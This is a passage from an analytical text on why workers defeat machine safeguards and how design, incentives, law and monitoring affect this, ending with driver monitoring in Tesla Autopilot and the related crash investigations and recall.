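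DGUV concludes that managers' behaviour has a huge influence, and *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022) reports a statistically significant link between superiors' tolerance, defeating and accidents. Managers probably do matter a good deal, since a supervisor who walks past a taped switch every morning without comment shows everyone that it is acceptable. But the doubling from 17.9% to 36.8% is a poor measure of their influence.

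The survey's "accident rate" appears to be the share of respondents who said that defeating a safeguard had ever caused an accident in their company or the companies they supervised. It doesn't account for how many people worked there or for how long. A consultant who looks after 20 companies is more likely than someone in a single workshop to know of both an accident and a superior who ignored the defeating of safeguards. Better-informed respondents would also be more likely to answer yes to both questions.

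The causation may also run the other way, with the accident making the superior aware of the defeated safeguard. The question was whether a superior had been aware of it, which DGUV treats as tolerance. But a superior who learned of a bridged switch only because someone lost a finger may never have tolerated it.

In companies with fewer than 50 employees, 59.1% of respondents said that a manager had known about the defeating, compared with 45% in large companies. Small companies were also much less likely to take defeating into account when buying machines (34.0% against 65.2%). Estimated defeating was higher in small companies (37.1% against 23.1%), and the difference is large enough to take seriously. However, the report also claims that every respondent who found defeating acceptable in at least some circumstances, 18.6% of the total, came from a small company. That cannot be right, because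 only 14% of all respondents found it acceptable.

Estimates of the number of injuries are even less reliable. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. In 2006, the insurers' accident statistics did not separately identify accidents caused by defeated safeguards, so this total was probably extrapolated from expert opinion. The 940 respondents to the earlier study attributed an average of 25% of machine accidents to defeated safeguards, with a standard deviation almost as large.

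### A minute saved at every fault

Respondents to the 2006 study gave 1,605 reasons for defeating safeguards, and 43% were about time: working faster, producing more, or pressure to do either. Another 15% were about convenience. Defeating a safeguard reliably saves a little time whenever someone would otherwise have to wait for it, while injuries are rare.

The study's figures allow a rough calculation of this incentive. Asked how much longer it would take to clear a fault without defeating the safeguard, 68 respondents gave an average answer of 59%. Suppose a machining centre stops ten times a shift over 220 shifts a year, and clearing a fault with the door interlock defeated takes 2 minutes. These figures and the ones below are invented, apart from the 59%. The time saved is

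2 × 0.59 × 10 × 220 ≈ 2,600 minutes, or 43 hours a year

That is about 12 minutes a shift, so the 12 minutes it takes to defeat the safeguard pay for themselves on the first day.

Suppose one in 100,000 of these interventions seriously injures the operator. With 2,200 interventions a year, he has a 2.2% chance of serious injury each year. Assume he is paid by output, earns €20 an hour, and would value avoiding the injury at €300,000. The company earns €80 from each extra hour of production after paying him, and an injury costs it €50,000 in lost production, investigations and higher premiums.

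| | Gain per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | €860 | €6,600 |
| Company | €3,440 | €1,100 |
| Both together | €4,300 | €7,700 |

On these figures, the operator loses more than the company gains when the interlock is defeated. The company gains because the operator bears most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own costs has little reason to check whether the door switch has been bypassed.

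The operator's behaviour needs a different explanation, since he loses money. He probably never experiences the €6,600 loss. He finishes more parts every day and has an 80% chance of working for ten years without an injury, but over 40 years his chance of being injured would be almost 60%. Apfeld and colleagues recommend showing workers the projected risk over a working life, because the risk per shift is too small to notice.

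The number of machines also changes what people learn from experience. A factory with 50 such machines would expect about one serious injury a year, and its managers would almost certainly notice the pattern, while a workshop with two would expect one in 23 years. This may partly explain why small companies seem to defeat more safeguards, although they also tend to have fewer safety staff.

The result depends heavily on the time saved. The 59% is an average of answers that ranged from 0 to 600%, and it would fall below 40% without the answers of 200% or more. If clearing a fault with the interlock working took only 20% longer, the company would gain about €1,170 a year by defeating it, against an expected loss of €1,100, leaving almost no net benefit. Operators also have motives other than money. Their pay depended on output in 28% of the cases in the study and did not in 52%. Workers on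 a fixed wage still gain an easier shift and fewer complaints about late orders.

### Drift towards the edge

The calculation explains why someone might defeat an interlock once. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an influential account of how such choices add up. He pictured work as having three boundaries, which mark where the company goes bankrupt, where the workload becomes unacceptable, and where the work becomes unsafe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the safety boundary.

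The monthly accounts show the financial boundary, and people feel the workload boundary as physical strain, but they may not notice the safety boundary until they have crossed it. Rasmussen pointed out that overlapping safeguards make this worse, because disabling one has no visible effect while the others still work.

If he is right, people will defeat safeguards where doing so saves effort, and the practice will spread from tasks that seem to need it to tasks that don't. The reasons people gave in the 2006 study fit the first prediction well. The study also provides suggestive evidence for the second. In 69% of cases, people who had defeated a safeguard for a particular kind of work left it defeated during automatic running, although restoring it would have been quick in 90% of cases.

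But the inspectors saw each machine only once, so they could not observe whether practices drifted over time. An operator who leaves the tongue in the switch after setting up may have done so from his first day. In 15% of the cases, the safeguard was already defeated when the operator first worked on the machine. Some safeguards may even be defeated before the machine enters normal use. In the IFA survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards on site, mostly during installation, testing and commissioning. A few reported machines that arrived with a substitute actuator for the switch.

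Rasmussen also allowed for pressure in the other direction, such as safety campaigns. His account is therefore consistent with either a rise or a fall in defeating, which makes it hard to refute with surveys. A proper test would follow the same machines from commissioning onwards and record when each safeguard first stopped working and for which task.

### When the defeated state becomes normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. Vaughan argued that each time a shuttle came back safely, they and their managers revised their idea of how much damage was acceptable, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.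 She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Apfeld and colleagues describe a very similar pattern on the shop floor, where "1,000 times nothing happened" turns into "nothing ever happens". On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Almost 90% of the operators knew that the safeguard was defeated, but only 7% felt unsafe using the machine. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) conclude in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* that operators significantly underestimate the hazard.

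That is probably true, but the comparison has weaknesses. Nobody recorded what the operators thought before they began working without the safeguard, so those who defeated it may already have considered the machine harmless. The ends of the scale described the severity of an injury, from slight harm to death or permanent disability, but operators may have been thinking about its likelihood instead. Operators themselves completed the operators' part of the form for only 70 of the 202 machines. An inspector completed it for 96 others, sometimes with the operator and sometimes by guessing what the operator would say. The ratings were similar whether or not company staff had helped to complete the form, which is somewhat reassuring.

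There is better evidence on what co-workers and managers accepted. In 60% of the cases, the company tolerated the defeating of safeguards, and 83% of operators thought that it benefited the company. In 14%, someone expected operators to do it, but some of that pressure came from co-workers, and Apfeld and colleagues conclude that the company itself actively expected it in only about 7%. By these figures, a defeated safeguard was an ordinary part of production in these workplaces, much as Vaughan would predict.

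The comparison with Challenger is limited, however. The shuttle engineers discussed the seals in formal reviews and recorded their reasons for accepting the damage. In the German companies, acceptance seems to have been mainly tacit. Only 32% of the companies addressed the defeating of safeguards at all, and 58% of operators were not fully clear about the consequences of being caught. Nearly a third regarded the safeguard as harassment, so they still knew what normal was supposed to be. San Salvador, where pressing the right buttons had become the "usual" way to open the irradiator door, fits Vaughan's account more closely.

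### What defeating does to calculated reliability

An earlier example assumed that someone bypassed an interlock for one shift a year. The IFA's estimates suggest far more than that. Consider an interlock that fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between the two highest performance levels. Suppose that nothing reveals a failure until a yearly test. The chance of a failure during the 8,760 hours of a year is about

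10⁻⁷ × 8,760 = 0.00088

A failure is equally likely at any time of year, so on average it lasts half a year before the test detects it. The interlock is therefore out of action 0.044% of the time on average, or just under four hours a year.

If one machine in ten has a permanently defeated interlock, as the IFA's respondents estimated for safeguards in general, the average unavailability across all machines is at least 0.10, about 230 times the unavailability from component failure alone. Perfect components would reduce the total from 0.1004 to 0.1000. Persuading people to restore one in ten of the defeated interlocks would reduce it by about 0.01, roughly 25 times as much.

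The 0.10 is a high estimate of unavailability per safeguard, because the survey counted machines with any permanently defeated safeguard. If each machine had four safeguards and people had defeated only one on each affected machine, the average would be 0.025, still almost 60 times the figure for component failure. If instead the experts had overestimated defeating by a factor of ten, the 0.10 would fall to 0.01, still over 20 times the component figure. The estimate leaves out the 17.2% of machines on which people defeat safeguards temporarily.

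The danger per hour differs between a hidden component failure and a taped switch. An operator who knows the interlock is off may keep their hands further from the tool, while someone relying on a failed interlock has no warning. But people tend to defeat a safeguard because they want to work where it would have stopped the machine. These effects could narrow or widen the gap between the two risks, but they would have to be very large to close it.

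Yearly testing should also find defeated interlocks, because a machine with a defeated interlock keeps running when the tester opens the door. But if someone can put the tongue back on the door in two minutes, the interlock may pass every yearly test even though it is defeated for the rest of the year.

### Misconduct or bad design

German law partly supports the view that defeating safeguards is misconduct. Workers must use machines and protective devices as intended, and companies that leave safeguards defeated violate the safety ordinance, according to *Machine safety* (2012), an article in KANBrief, the newsletter of Germany's commission on safety standards. Among the IFA's respondents, 81.4% said that defeating should never be tolerated, and 48.8% wanted managers to respond more severely. Some of the operators' answers in the 2006 study are also hard to defend. About 29% said they were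 happy to accept the extra risk, and 32% thought they did not need a safeguard on the machine.

The same KANBrief article puts more of the responsibility on manufacturers. They must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes people defeating a safeguard that obstructs their work. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) goes further, attributing most defeating to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept.

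Whether operators could have done the work with the safeguard in place is the most useful evidence in this dispute. Of the 100 machines that Apfeld and colleagues found with safeguards defeated for automatic running, 60 had no safe way to carry out the necessary manual interventions. For setting up and other special tasks, the figure was 63 out of 82. Operators of those machines could not have finished the job by following the rules. An earlier chapter of the study gives a conflicting figure of only 30% to 40% for machines that lacked a safe solution. Even the lower figure is too high for misconduct to be the whole explanation for defeated safeguards.

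A substantial group of machines had a safe mode that people ignored. Many of their operators had practical complaints. On five of the eight machining centres in this group with defeats during automatic running, the safeguard restricted the view of the work, and on seven of the 12 computer-controlled lathes and milling machines it slowed the job. Not every complaint was convincing. According to the study, opening the door of a machining centre hardly improves the view, because coolant and flying metal chips hide the workpiece anyway.

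The large gap between interlocked doors and light curtains favours the design explanation over individual carelessness, because the same people work with both types of safeguard and carelessness should affect them about equally. Of the defeated machines with a known year of construction, 58% dated from 1995 or later. This also favours the design explanation, but it is weaker evidence because the study did not establish how many machines of each age the companies owned. It does at least show that obsolete equipment was not the main problem.

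Punishment also has a practical limit. Suppose the operator in the earlier example ignores the risk of injury and considers only the €860 a year he gains. If he has a 5% chance of being caught each year, the penalty would have to exceed €17,000 to outweigh the gain, unless managers raised the chance of detection. Harsher penalties also give operators more reason to hide defeated safeguards and the faults behind them. In the study, 31% of operators already sometimes concealed a fault and fixed it themselves, which keeps the manufacturer from learning that the machine jams.

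A fair rule would be to find out whether a workable safe method existed before blaming the operator. If none existed, the responsibility lies mainly with the machine's manufacturer and the company that bought it and kept it running. If one existed and the operator knew about it, discipline is reasonable, provided it also applies to any supervisor who knew the safeguard was being defeated and said nothing. Leaving an interlock defeated during automatic production, when nobody needs to reach in, is the hardest case to excuse. Even then, a manager should first find out why someone defeated it, because the next operator will be using the same machine.

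## Designing safeguards that people leave in place

A manager who finds a spare metal tongue in the door switch of a machining centre can make the interlock harder to defeat, for instance by fitting a uniquely coded switch. Or she can find out what the operator gained by defeating the interlock and change the machine so that doing so no longer gives him that advantage.

### Why hardening alone moves the workaround

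Apfeld argues in *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* that as long as the operator has a reason to defeat a safeguard, obstacles only change how and where it happens. If hiding a switch prevents the use of a spare tongue, somebody will eventually bridge the wires in the control cabinet or alter the safety controller's program. The operator may need a specialist's help, but Apfeld expects him to get it sooner or later.

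The earlier calculation of incentives makes this plausible. On its invented figures, the company gained €3,440 a year from a defeated interlock, or about €16 a shift. If hardening the interlock means that defeating it takes an electrician four hours at €60 an hour, rather than 12 minutes, the company recovers the €240 cost in 15 shifts. Cutting the delay at each fault from 59% to 20% would remove about two-thirds of the gain for as long as the machine runs.

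The new workaround can also be worse than the old one. Anyone walking past can see a tongue hanging from a switch and pull it out. A bridged wire in a locked cabinet is hard to spot and takes an electrician to undo, so it will probably stay longer. But fewer people can install one, so hardening may well reduce the number of defeated safeguards while making the remaining ones harder to find.

Making a safeguard harder to defeat is most useful once people have little incentive to defeat it. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, warns that people may defeat a safeguard even for a small benefit if doing so takes little time or material. Apfeld recommends first removing the incentive, then making the safeguard harder to defeat, and finally having the control system detect when it has been defeated. Some ways of preventing defeat also make maintenance harder.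 For example, a welded or riveted actuator is a poor choice if the switch is likely to fail and need quick replacement.

### The IFA matrix, task by task

To remove an incentive, a designer first has to find it. The IFA developed an assessment matrix for this purpose, which ISO 14119 has adopted. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains the method. Someone who knows the machine takes one safeguard at a time, lists the tasks it affects, and answers three questions about each:

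1. Is the task permitted in the operating mode people use for it?
2. Can people do the task without defeating the safeguard?
3. What would they gain if the safeguard were not there?

Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020) has a blank copy of the matrix that lists possible gains, including speed, convenience, precision, a better view, less walking and fewer interruptions. The assessor scores each one 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (substantial). A "no" to either of the first two questions makes the incentive "high", whatever the gains. Otherwise, a single + is enough to make it "present", and it is "low" only if every gain scores 0.

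A hypothetical machining centre has an interlocked door. In automatic mode, it runs only with the door closed. In setting mode, a technician can move the workpiece slowly with the door open. The tool changer, an arm that swaps cutting tools, moves only in automatic mode.

| Task and mode | Permitted in this mode? | Possible without defeating? | Gain from defeating | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
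| Machining a part (automatic) | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
| Changing the workpiece (automatic, between parts) | Yes | Yes | Speed + | Present |
| Clearing metal chips (automatic, between parts) | Yes | Yes | Speed ++, fewer interruptions + | Present |
| Aligning a new workpiece (setting) | Yes | Yes | Speed + | Present |
| Finding out why the tool changer sticks (automatic) | Yes | No: the arm has to move, and the closed door hides it | Not scored | High |

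The door's overall rating is "high", the rating of its worst row. The IFA does not allow averaging across tasks, because people who defeat a safeguard for one rare job often leave it defeated. If the assessor scored the three levels 1, 2 and 3, the five rows would average 2, or "present", and the result would not show the one job that nobody can do safely.

The rows also suggest remedies. A mode that moves the tool changer slowly while the technician holds an enabling switch would change the "no" to a "yes". If the door stays locked for a fixed ten seconds after each part, a sensor that unlocks it once the spindle stops would save time at every workpiece change. A conveyor that carries the chips away would reduce interventions.

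The matrix would not fully reflect the benefit of the conveyor, because it records only whether a gain is present, not how large it is or how often people do the task. A slight gain once a year counts the same as a large gain fifty times a day. This is acceptable for finding problems but poor for deciding which to fix first. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, suggests scoring 11 possible gains, setting an acceptable limit, and checking whether several small gains add up to a large one. This would help with ranking, although any limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

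If the incentive to defeat a safeguard is "high", the machine is unsafe and the manufacturer may not give it a CE mark, the declaration that it meets EU requirements. A "present" incentive needs further investigation, since what people do also depends on the pressure they are under and what the company tolerates. If the incentive is "low" and people still defeat the safeguard, DGUV concludes that the cause is not poor machine design. Discipline is easiest to justify in that case.

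The answers depend heavily on who gives them. DGUV's *MaSeM*, the web version of the method, is meant only for people familiar with operating the machine. A designer who has never cleared chips from it could easily enter zeros throughout. DGUV's explanation of the method doesn't compare the scores with what operators later did, so it doesn't show how well the scores predict whether operators will defeat a safeguard.

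### A longer tool, tried in Quebec

Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah developed a tool inspired by ISO 14119 for machines already in use. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) lists 72 possible incentives for bypassing, drawn from the literature, in five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate. The list covers causes that the IFA matrix leaves out, such as managers who ignore bypassing or operators who do not know that a safeguard is required. The user identifies the incentives that apply to a task, and the tool estimates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high.

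Haghighi first tried the tool on five accident reports. Five health and safety practitioners at four manufacturing companies in Quebec then applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities. Some activities involved several safeguards, so the results in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* comprise 46 ratings:

| Probability of bypassing | Ratings |
|---|---|
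| High | 7 |
| Significant | 13 |
| Moderate | 24 |
| Low | 2 |

Six of the seven "high" ratings were for enclosures or control panels with interlocks, and the other was for a light curtain. The tasks included programming a robot, adjusting a conveyor's speed and troubleshooting a press. No fence received a rating above "moderate". This fits the German finding that people defeat interlocked doors more often than other safeguards, although the Quebec figures are practitioners' estimates too.

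The practitioners reported 82% satisfaction with the tool. This is an encouraging sign that people find it usable, but it comes from five users at companies that volunteered, and it does not measure whether bypassing fell. The practitioners did not operate the machines, so the researchers recommend including operators in the assessment.

The two methods can also give different ratings. At one company, practitioners rated all eight activities "significant", and in every case one of the incentives was that the job required removing the safeguard. If the machine has to run during those jobs, they would all be rated "high" under the IFA matrix. The longer list is better for finding organisational causes, but a yes-or-no question seems better for identifying a machine that nobody can operate safely.

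### Which measures have evidence behind them

Most of the measures that specialists recommend rest on their judgement and on the reasons operators give for defeating safeguards.

| Measure | Evidence that it reduces defeating |
|---|---|
| Setting mode with reduced speed and an enabling switch | Many machines with defeated safeguards in the 2006 study lacked a safe way to do the job |
| Better view of the work | Operators' complaints |
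| Fewer false stops | Operators' complaints, and accidents such as the one at Soreq |
| Control logic that detects a defeated switch | Expert judgement |
| Authorised bypass | Expert judgement |
| Clear commitment from managers | Survey opinion |

The last row comes from the IFA's survey. EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* reports that two-thirds of respondents considered a clear commitment from management particularly effective. None of this evidence comes from counting defeated safeguards before and after a change.

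Such a count would be feasible. If 27% of machines have defeated safeguards, as the IFA's respondents estimated, a trial would need about 135 machines in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. A trial that measured injuries would have to be far larger, because accidents are much rarer. The main difficulty would be getting accurate observations, since operators may restore the safeguards before an inspector arrives.

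### Setting modes, windows and false stops

A setting mode lets a technician safely do work that is impossible with the door closed. *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019) specifies three conditions for setting up a running machine with its guard open. The automatic controls must be off, the speed or power must be reduced where possible, and the technician must use an enabling switch together with either a control that moves the machine in small steps or an electronic handwheel.

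Reduced speed gives the technician time to react. Suppose she needs half a second to let go of the enabling switch, and the machine takes another 0.1 seconds to stop. A part moving at 1 metre a second would travel up to 600 mm in that time. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah give the example of reducing speed to a quarter, which would cut that distance to 150 mm.

A special mode can also become a workaround. Some machines have a process-observation mode, which lets people watch production at close range with few technical safeguards. This mode is allowed only under narrow conditions, which the company enforces only through its own rules. An operator who uses it for ordinary production has defeated the safeguard without tampering with a switch, and the IFA matrix classifies this as a task in a prohibited mode. A setting mode is less open to abuse if it is too slow for production.

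Operators also open doors because they can't see the work. DGUV recommends windows large enough to show the process, deflectors or extraction to keep coolant and chips out of the line of sight, and lighting that works with the machine switched off. If a window is not enough, Otto suggests a camera or mirror. These are cheap compared with a new control system, but a camera will not help an operator who needs to hear or feel what the tool is doing.

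Reducing unnecessary stops similarly reduces the incentive to defeat a safeguard. Suppose dust causes a light curtain to stop a machine five times a shift, while a hand is in danger once in ten years. At 220 shifts a year, the operator will experience 11,000 false stops for each real one and will reasonably come to regard the curtain as broken. Cleaning or replacing the curtain would deal with the cause of the false stops.

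Even a justified stop should waste as little time and material as possible. DGUV's checklist covers whether the machine can restart immediately after someone opens a guard and whether the unfinished workpiece is still usable. It also covers area shut-offs, which stop one part of a production line without the rest. An operator who has to scrap an expensive part every time he opens the door has a strong reason to defeat the interlock, even if the switch is reliable.

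### Control logic that notices a door that never opens

If an operator has to open the door to load each part, the control system can check that the door switch changes state between one part and the next. Apfeld points out that the ordinary production controller already has the necessary information. On a machine loaded by hand, the check could work as follows:

1. The machine finishes a part and waits for a new one.
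2. The operator opens the door, changes the part and closes the door again.
3. The controller allows the next cycle only if the switch has signalled "open" and then "closed".

If someone puts a spare tongue in the switch, the signal stays at "closed" and the machine will not start. Apfeld suggests the same approach for a light beam that nobody interrupts, since people may be reaching round it. He expects lost production to stop most people from trying again. This seems likely if the safeguard causes little trouble, but much less likely if people cannot do their job with it working.

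The check will not catch every bypass. An operator could pull the tongue out and push it back for each part, although this would save him little time. Someone who bypasses the interlock only while clearing a fault may not disturb the expected sequence. The programmer must also allow for legitimate cycles without a door opening, such as a warm-up run, or the check will cause false stops and give people a reason to disable it.

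### Bypasses with a time limit

Suppose a door switch fails at 8 p.m. on Friday and the replacement will not arrive until 8 a.m. on Monday. If the only official option is to stop production for the weekend, the shift may well tape the switch and say nothing. An authorised bypass is a controlled alternative with three parts:

- **A time limit.** The controller ignores the failed switch until 8 a.m. on Monday and then stops the machine.
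- **A named owner.** One manager approves the bypass, records it and is responsible for ending it.
- **A substitute protection.** Someone bolts the door shut so that it works as a fixed guard, and anyone who needs to go inside locks out the machine first.

One such weekend disables the interlock for 60 hours, or 0.7% of a year, and the bolted door still keeps people out. The air hose at Illiopolis was an authorised bypass, but its only one of these features was the need for a supervisor's approval, and the operator could easily use the hose without it.

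Otto is stricter and rejects disabling a protective device even in exceptional cases. That is a good rule for spare actuators, because their use has no time limit and soon becomes routine. It is harder to defend for a failed switch if the substitute protects people equally well. For process plants, IEC 61511, the standard for their automatic safety systems, already requires other protection while a safety function is bypassed and a time limit on the bypass.

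ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, describes a related option called operation in a degraded condition, in which a machine may keep running for a limited time after a defined fault, but not as a regular way of working. ZVEI noted that no standard yet described this function.

The main danger is that a temporary bypass will be renewed repeatedly. If a manager extends the same bypass every Monday, the interlock is permanently defeated, even though each extension is documented. Counting extensions as well as new bypasses would reveal this, and a second extension could require approval from someone outside production, who has less to gain from keeping the machine running.

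### What the law requires of makers and employers

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027. Until then, new machines must meet the Directive, on which DGUV's guide is based. Some older accounts give the date as 14 January, which was in the Regulation's original text before the EU corrected it.

Both laws require manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse and to fit guards that are not easy to bypass and that obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. If a machine has to run with a guard open, selecting that mode must disable all other modes. Dangerous movements must then require continuous pressure on a control and take place only under reduced-risk conditions, and it must not be possible to trigger them by acting on the machine's sensors. If a manufacturer cannot meet all these conditions, it must provide other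 protection.

The Regulation will also require machines to collect evidence of changes to safety-relevant software, whether or not the changes were legitimate, and to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. These records should make it easier to find alterations to a safety controller, one of the places where Apfeld expects workarounds to move, but they will not reveal a bridged wire.

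German law requires manufacturers to monitor how customers use their machines after the sale, including use with defeated safeguards. DGUV tells manufacturers to apply what they learn to later designs, to make sure that their service staff neither defeat safeguards nor recommend doing so, and never to supply a spare actuator with the machine.

Employers' duties come mainly from separate laws on work equipment. In Germany, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), employers must assess the hazards before buying a machine and involve their workers and safety specialists. If they find a defeated safeguard, they must restore it immediately. DGUV also advises them to find out why someone defeated it, fix the cause and carry out spot checks. An employer who makes major changes to a machine can take on a manufacturer's legal duties, but normally not by adding a setting mode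 that lowers the risk.

Tolerating a defeated safeguard can be a crime. After an apprentice died at a glass-grinding machine whose light barrier someone had removed, a German court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the removal. Maintenance and production managers also received fines.

### The seat belt interlock of 1974

US regulators required 1974 model cars without automatic protection such as airbags to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. At the time, most Americans did not wear belts. This was the best-known attempt to impose an interlock on the general public. It had a large effect, but Congress abolished the requirement within about a year.

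The designers anticipated some forms of defeat. Occupants had to sit down before buckling up, so leaving the seat belt permanently fastened behind them did not work. Checking that a machine's door opens between parts applies the same principle. But a bag of groceries or a dog on the seat could register as an unbelted passenger and stop the car from starting. Many cars had a button under the bonnet that allowed a single start if the system failed, a form of authorised bypass.

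In roadside observations that Leon Robertson published in 1975, about 59% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a warning light. Buyers of the newer cars may have differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a doubling. The other 41% of drivers in cars with the interlock had either defeated it or unbuckled after starting the engine.

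The seat-belt interlock annoyed habitual belt-wearers when it malfunctioned and everyone else on every trip. Many drivers complained, and in October 1974 Congress prohibited regulators from requiring the interlock or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. A factory worker who dislikes a safeguard can only defeat it or complain to a manager, but drivers could also vote against the politicians who kept it.

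In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts, and other states followed. With police enforcement, reminders and changing attitudes, belt use reached 90% in 2016, well above the level in the interlock cars. As with the Norwegian eye-protection rule, compliance was easy to check. But the rise took more than 30 years, whereas the interlock had roughly doubled belt use in new cars almost immediately.

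## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

The 1974 seat belt interlock only had to check whether the belt was fastened. Cars that steer and brake by themselves depend on the driver's attention, which no switch can detect.

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented of these systems. It holds a set speed, keeps its distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes this as Level 2, or partial driving automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. The driver must always watch the road, know what the system cannot handle and be ready to take over at any moment, since the car may make a dangerous error without warning. Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also Level 2, despite its name.

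Drivers of partly automated cars are required to keep watching the road, a procedural rule that is hard to follow. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites research indicating that people are poor at passive monitoring and become complacent when a system works reliably for long periods. Carmakers therefore add driver monitoring, an engineering control meant to enforce the rule. Like the vigilance devices on trains, it can only measure behavior that usually accompanies attention.

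### Hands, face and eyes

Tesla's Autopilot originally monitored drivers by measuring torque, the turning force their hands applied to the steering wheel. It counted a light force as a hand on the wheel. An attentive driver whose hand rests still may apply no force and get a warning, while someone reading a phone can avoid the warning by applying light force with the other hand. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel while touching the wheel with a hand resting on his knee, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

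Some carmakers put a touch sensor in the steering wheel rim that detects a hand electrically, so the driver does not have to turn the wheel to register. This prevents many false warnings but does not detect where the driver is looking. A camera aimed at the driver's face comes much closer to measuring attention, because driving is mainly a visual task. Simpler systems track head direction, and others also track the eyes.

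| Sensor | Attentive driver it may wrongly warn | Inattentive driver it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Hands resting still on the wheel | One hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone |
| Touch | Hands just off the wheel, ready to grip | One hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone |
| Camera tracking the head | Turning to check a side road | Facing forwards with eyes lowered |
| Camera tracking the eyes | Eyes hard to detect in poor light | Looking at the road while thinking about something else |

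### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was following another car along US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. As the road approached an exit lane, Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between the exit and the main lanes, where one of the painted lines was worn. Autopilot no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated towards its set speed. The Tesla hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 114 km/h, and the driver died.

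The driver neither braked nor steered in the 5.9 seconds between the steering movement and the impact. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with playing it online. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him. It named overreliance on Autopilot as part of the probable cause and the car's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor.

The monitoring could not have helped in those last seconds. The torque sensor had stopped detecting the driver's hands only about six seconds before the crash. On this kind of road, the system gave its first visual warning only after three minutes without detected torque, in which time a car at 105 km/h travels more than 5 km. Audible warnings followed 15 and 25 seconds later, and after another 5 seconds the car began to slow to a stop. European rules required a warning within 15 seconds, which would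 also have been too late. A camera might have helped, because if the driver was playing the game, he had probably been looking at the phone well before the car left its lane.

Earlier in the trip, the reminders had worked as designed. During the last 19 minutes, the driver received two visual warnings, one of which escalated to an audible warning. Over the whole trip, the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for 34.4% of the time Autopilot was on. The driver could meet the monitoring system's requirements while leaving most of the driving to the car.

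The driver also knew about the danger, but this could help him only if he was watching when the fault occurred. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. The car's records show two similar movements to the left in the preceding month, apparently at the same place, and he corrected the steering within two seconds both times. Four days before he died, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the barrier again.

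The end of the barrier had a crash attenuator, a steel cushion that collapses to slow a car gradually, whether or not the driver is paying attention. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier at more than 120 km/h, and that driver survived. The highway police failed to report the damage, and the road authority had not yet replaced the cushion. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working.

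### A recall and an inquiry into the recall

Some drivers found Autopilot's reminders annoying, and a company marketed a "nag reduction device" to silence them. In 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered the company to stop. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* describes the product as disabling an important safeguard. The device was much like the spare actuators sold for door switches. Action against a seller can remove a product from the market, but it does not stop drivers from improvising.

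In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. The investigation grew to cover roughly 1,000 crashes of all kinds. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds beforehand, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. An attentive driver could probably have avoided many of these crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

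Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles in December 2023. It acknowledged in its filing that the controls ["may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse"]. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

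Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. It had three main concerns:

- At least 20 crashes involved cars that already had the update.
- With the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA's testers found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, as reported in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).
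- Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

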